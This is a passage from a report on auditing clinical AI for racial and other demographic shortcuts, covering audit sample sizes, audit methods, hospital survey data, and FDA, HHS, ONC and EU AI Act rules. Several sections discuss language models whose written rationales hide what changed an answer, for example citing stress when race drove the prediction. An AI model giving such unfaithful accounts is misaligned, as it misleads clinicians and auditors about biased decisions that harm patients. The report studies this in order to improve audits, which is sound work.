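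The number of cases needed may be the largest obstacle. If predictions flip in 20% of pairs, an audit of a single factor needs about 400 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 6.3 points, and 1,600 pairs for the same chance of detecting one of 3.1 points. With 1,600 pairs, an audit of 50 factors could reliably detect only effects of at least 4.6 points. Sets of 50 cases written by clinicians, such as Q-Pain, are far too small to find effects like those in hiring and loans. Reducing noise helps, since an audit needs only about a quarter as many pairs if predictions flip in 5% of them instead of 20%.

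A medical audit should keep the factors that model rationales cite, so that the auditor can learn how often race actually affects the prediction when a rationale cites it.

### Which audit catches which shortcut

Besides making paired edits, an auditor can compare error rates between groups of real patients, or test the model at hospitals that supplied none of its training data. Both methods work without a rationale, and they apply to image models and risk scores as well as language models.

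| Audit | What it can catch | What it can miss | Does it require patients' recorded race? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired edits of notes | Reliance on a stated attribute, or on any stand-in the auditor edits | Stand-ins that the edits leave in place, and cues in images | No |
| Error rates by group | Worse performance for a group, whatever the cue | A bias that the diagnostic labels share | Yes, to compare racial groups |
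| Validation at new hospitals | Site shortcuts, and any other shortcut that stops working there | A shortcut that works equally well at both hospitals | Only for results by race |

Paired edits give the clearest evidence of cause, but only for the details the auditor changes. In the notes Adam and colleagues studied, bruising and mentions of a husband still indicated race after the researchers had deleted explicit mentions of it. If a model relies on such clues, swapping "Black" and "white" may not change its prediction.

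Comparing error rates by group covers those clues, because it measures what happens to real patients. But it can't explain a gap, since milder disease or poorer labels in one group could produce the same gap as a shortcut. It can also miss a shortcut. The program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted healthcare costs, and an audit that checked its predictions against costs alone could have found it fair. They found the bias by comparing patients' health.

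Validation at new hospitals exposed the scanner and marker cues in the pneumonia and COVID-19 networks, because those cues stopped predicting disease there. This validation is a weaker test for shortcuts based on race, sex or age, which may be linked to the disease in the same way at the original and new hospitals. A hospital that tests an image score could also check whether the score rises with age among healthy patients.

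Missing race data mainly affects comparisons of error rates. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 10,000 patients. If 5% belong to one racial group and one in ten of those has the disease, the group includes only 50 sick patients. If the model misses 10 of them, its miss rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 33%. If race is missing from 40% of the records, about 30 of the 50 remain and the range widens to roughly 10% to 37%. The patients with missing data may also differ from the rest, for example because they arrived too ill to answer questions. Combining several small groups under "other" gives a larger sample, but a high miss rate in one group can then offset a low rate in another.

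Paired edits can avoid both problems because an auditor can write any group into any note. But they test how the model responds to a label, and real patients from that group may have notes that differ in many other ways. Reading rationales can't replace paired edits or a comparison of error rates. A hospital with little time should probably compare error rates first, because this measures harm to its own patients, and then use paired edits to investigate any gap in a model that reads text.

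### How many hospitals check for bias

Most American hospitals that use predictive AI report some check for bias. The ONC, the federal office for health information technology, analyzed a survey in which 71% of hospitals reported using predictive AI in their electronic health records in 2024. Of those, 74% had evaluated at least some of their models for bias, 21% did not know, and about 5% reported no evaluation. The share that had evaluated all or most of their models rose from 44% in 2023 to 57% in 2024.

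These figures probably overstate how careful hospitals are. About half of the hospitals responded, and those with active AI programs may have been more willing to do so. The chief information officer typically answered, and the results don't show whether an "evaluation" meant comparing error rates or just reading the vendor's materials. Hospitals were also less thorough about bias than about accuracy, which 71% had evaluated for all or most of their models.

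A *Health Affairs* study of the 2023 answers also found that 44% of hospitals checked for bias, and Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* says they used their own data for these checks. According to the University of Minnesota, hospitals with more money and technical expertise were more likely to evaluate their models than poorer hospitals or those that relied on outside developers. In the ONC survey, 80% of the hospitals using predictive AI had models from an outside developer, the company that supplied their health records software.

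The survey covered models that classify patients or give them a risk score. It therefore doesn't show how many hospitals test language models, or whether any hospital compares rationales with paired edits.

### The FDA and the "basis" of a recommendation

The American rule that comes closest to treating a written rationale as a safeguard is an exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law. It excludes some decision support software from the definition of a medical device, so developers can sell that software without the FDA's permission. The FDA explains how it interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued in January. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis of a recommendation and so need not rely primarily on the software. Software that analyzes medical images does not qualify.

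According to the National Law Review, to meet this condition developers should identify the intended users, describe the inputs and data quality, and explain the methods, data sources, validation and limitations in plain language. The output should also include patient-specific details so that the clinician can review the recommendation.

A language model's rationale looks like this kind of detail, but the list doesn't include a test of whether the rationale is faithful. If a model changes its answer because of a patient's race and then cites stress and anxiety, the clinician can review those reasons without learning that race affected the answer. A fluent rationale might also help a developer argue that the product is exempt from the FDA's review. The validation results are more likely to reveal a shortcut, if the developer reports them separately for each patient group.

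Emergency software may not qualify for the exemption even with a rationale. According to *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, the FDA considers that clinicians may be unable to review the basis of a recommendation when a decision is time-critical, but has not made clear which decisions count as time-critical. Triage seems an obvious candidate. Covington also lists AI among the subjects the guidance does not address. The FDA is still considering how to regulate generative AI, and Reuter (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*, reports that the agency published a discussion paper in August.

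### Discrimination by decision tools

Federal anti-discrimination law applies to a tool whether or not it is a medical device. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule that applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* explains that these include formulas, flowcharts and risk assessments as well as AI.

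The rule also requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *ACA Section 1557 Final Regulations* (2024) gives May 1, 2025 as the compliance deadline for hospitals.

The duty to identify risky tools fits risk scores better than image models. A risk score may have a field for race, but a chest X-ray model has none, even if it can recognize race from the image. The general ban on discrimination still covers the X-ray model, but a hospital that searched only for tools with demographic inputs would overlook the model.

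The rule doesn't prescribe a specific test, so a hospital could claim that reading rationales for mentions of race was a reasonable effort. This would be a poor way to look for discrimination, because rationales often omit what changed an answer. Comparing error rates across patient groups would be much stronger evidence of effort.

It is unclear how strictly the government will enforce the rule. The American College of Radiology wrote before the 2025 deadline that staff changes and the removal of guidance from government websites had made HHS's intentions less clear. In October 2025, a federal court struck down the parts of the rule on gender identity. In June 2026, HHS said it would keep enforcing the protections for race, color, national origin, age and disability, and the remaining protections against sex discrimination.

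A later change may matter more for shortcuts. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a new rule that ends the department's use of the disparate impact standard under Title VI, the main federal law against racial discrimination in federally funded programs. Under that standard, a practice could count as discrimination because of its unequal effects, even if nobody intended them. Developers rarely intend a demographic shortcut, so unequal effects are usually the main evidence of one. Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so the change may also make the rule on decision tools harder to enforce against unintended shortcuts.

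### A transparency rule about to end

Since January 2025, developers of federally certified health records software have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool the software offers. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that these "source attributes" include the data the tool learned from, its known risks, how the developer validated it and how well it performs. Developers must also manage each tool's risks.

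Both requirements are still in force in early December 2026, but they will end on December 28. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final HTI-5 rule, removes them as part of a wider reduction in certification requirements. ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria, according to its summary of the proposal. The final rule removes 14 and revises seven but still abolishes the AI disclosures, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026).

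The office argued that clinicians rarely read the disclosures while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule already cover the safety of algorithms. Nonalgorithmic agrees that few clinicians read them but replies that the main readers were the hospital committees that buy and monitor software. This seems right, because a committee can use a validation table to decide which groups to test, while a clinician on a night shift can't do much with it. Many decision support tools also fall outside the FDA's review, so the nondiscrimination rule is the only federal protection that covers them.

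The disclosures never showed what drove an individual answer, and a written rationale did not count as evidence under the requirement. They provided the background a hospital needs for an audit, such as whether the training data included patients like its own. After December 28, hospitals that want this information will have to require it in the purchase contract, and Nonalgorithmic recommends requiring it again with every update. Hospitals could also require the results of paired edits and error rates by group, which would be more useful than a promise that the model gives reasons for its answers.

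### Data and explanation duties in Europe

The European Union's AI Act contains both kinds of safeguard, a duty to examine data and a right to an explanation. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination. They must also give users enough information to interpret the output, including, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including emergency triage, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

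The right to an explanation applies to the listed uses but not to AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product. It would therefore cover a triage system but not most software that diagnoses disease from X-rays. A patient who receives a significant adverse decision can ask the hospital to explain the main elements of the decision and the AI system's role in it.

The Act doesn't specify how to check that such an explanation is faithful. A hospital might answer a patient's request with the model's own rationale, which could list real symptoms but omit that the model would have rated the case as more urgent if the patient were a man. The duty to examine data is more likely to help a developer find that shortcut, because it doesn't depend on what the model writes.
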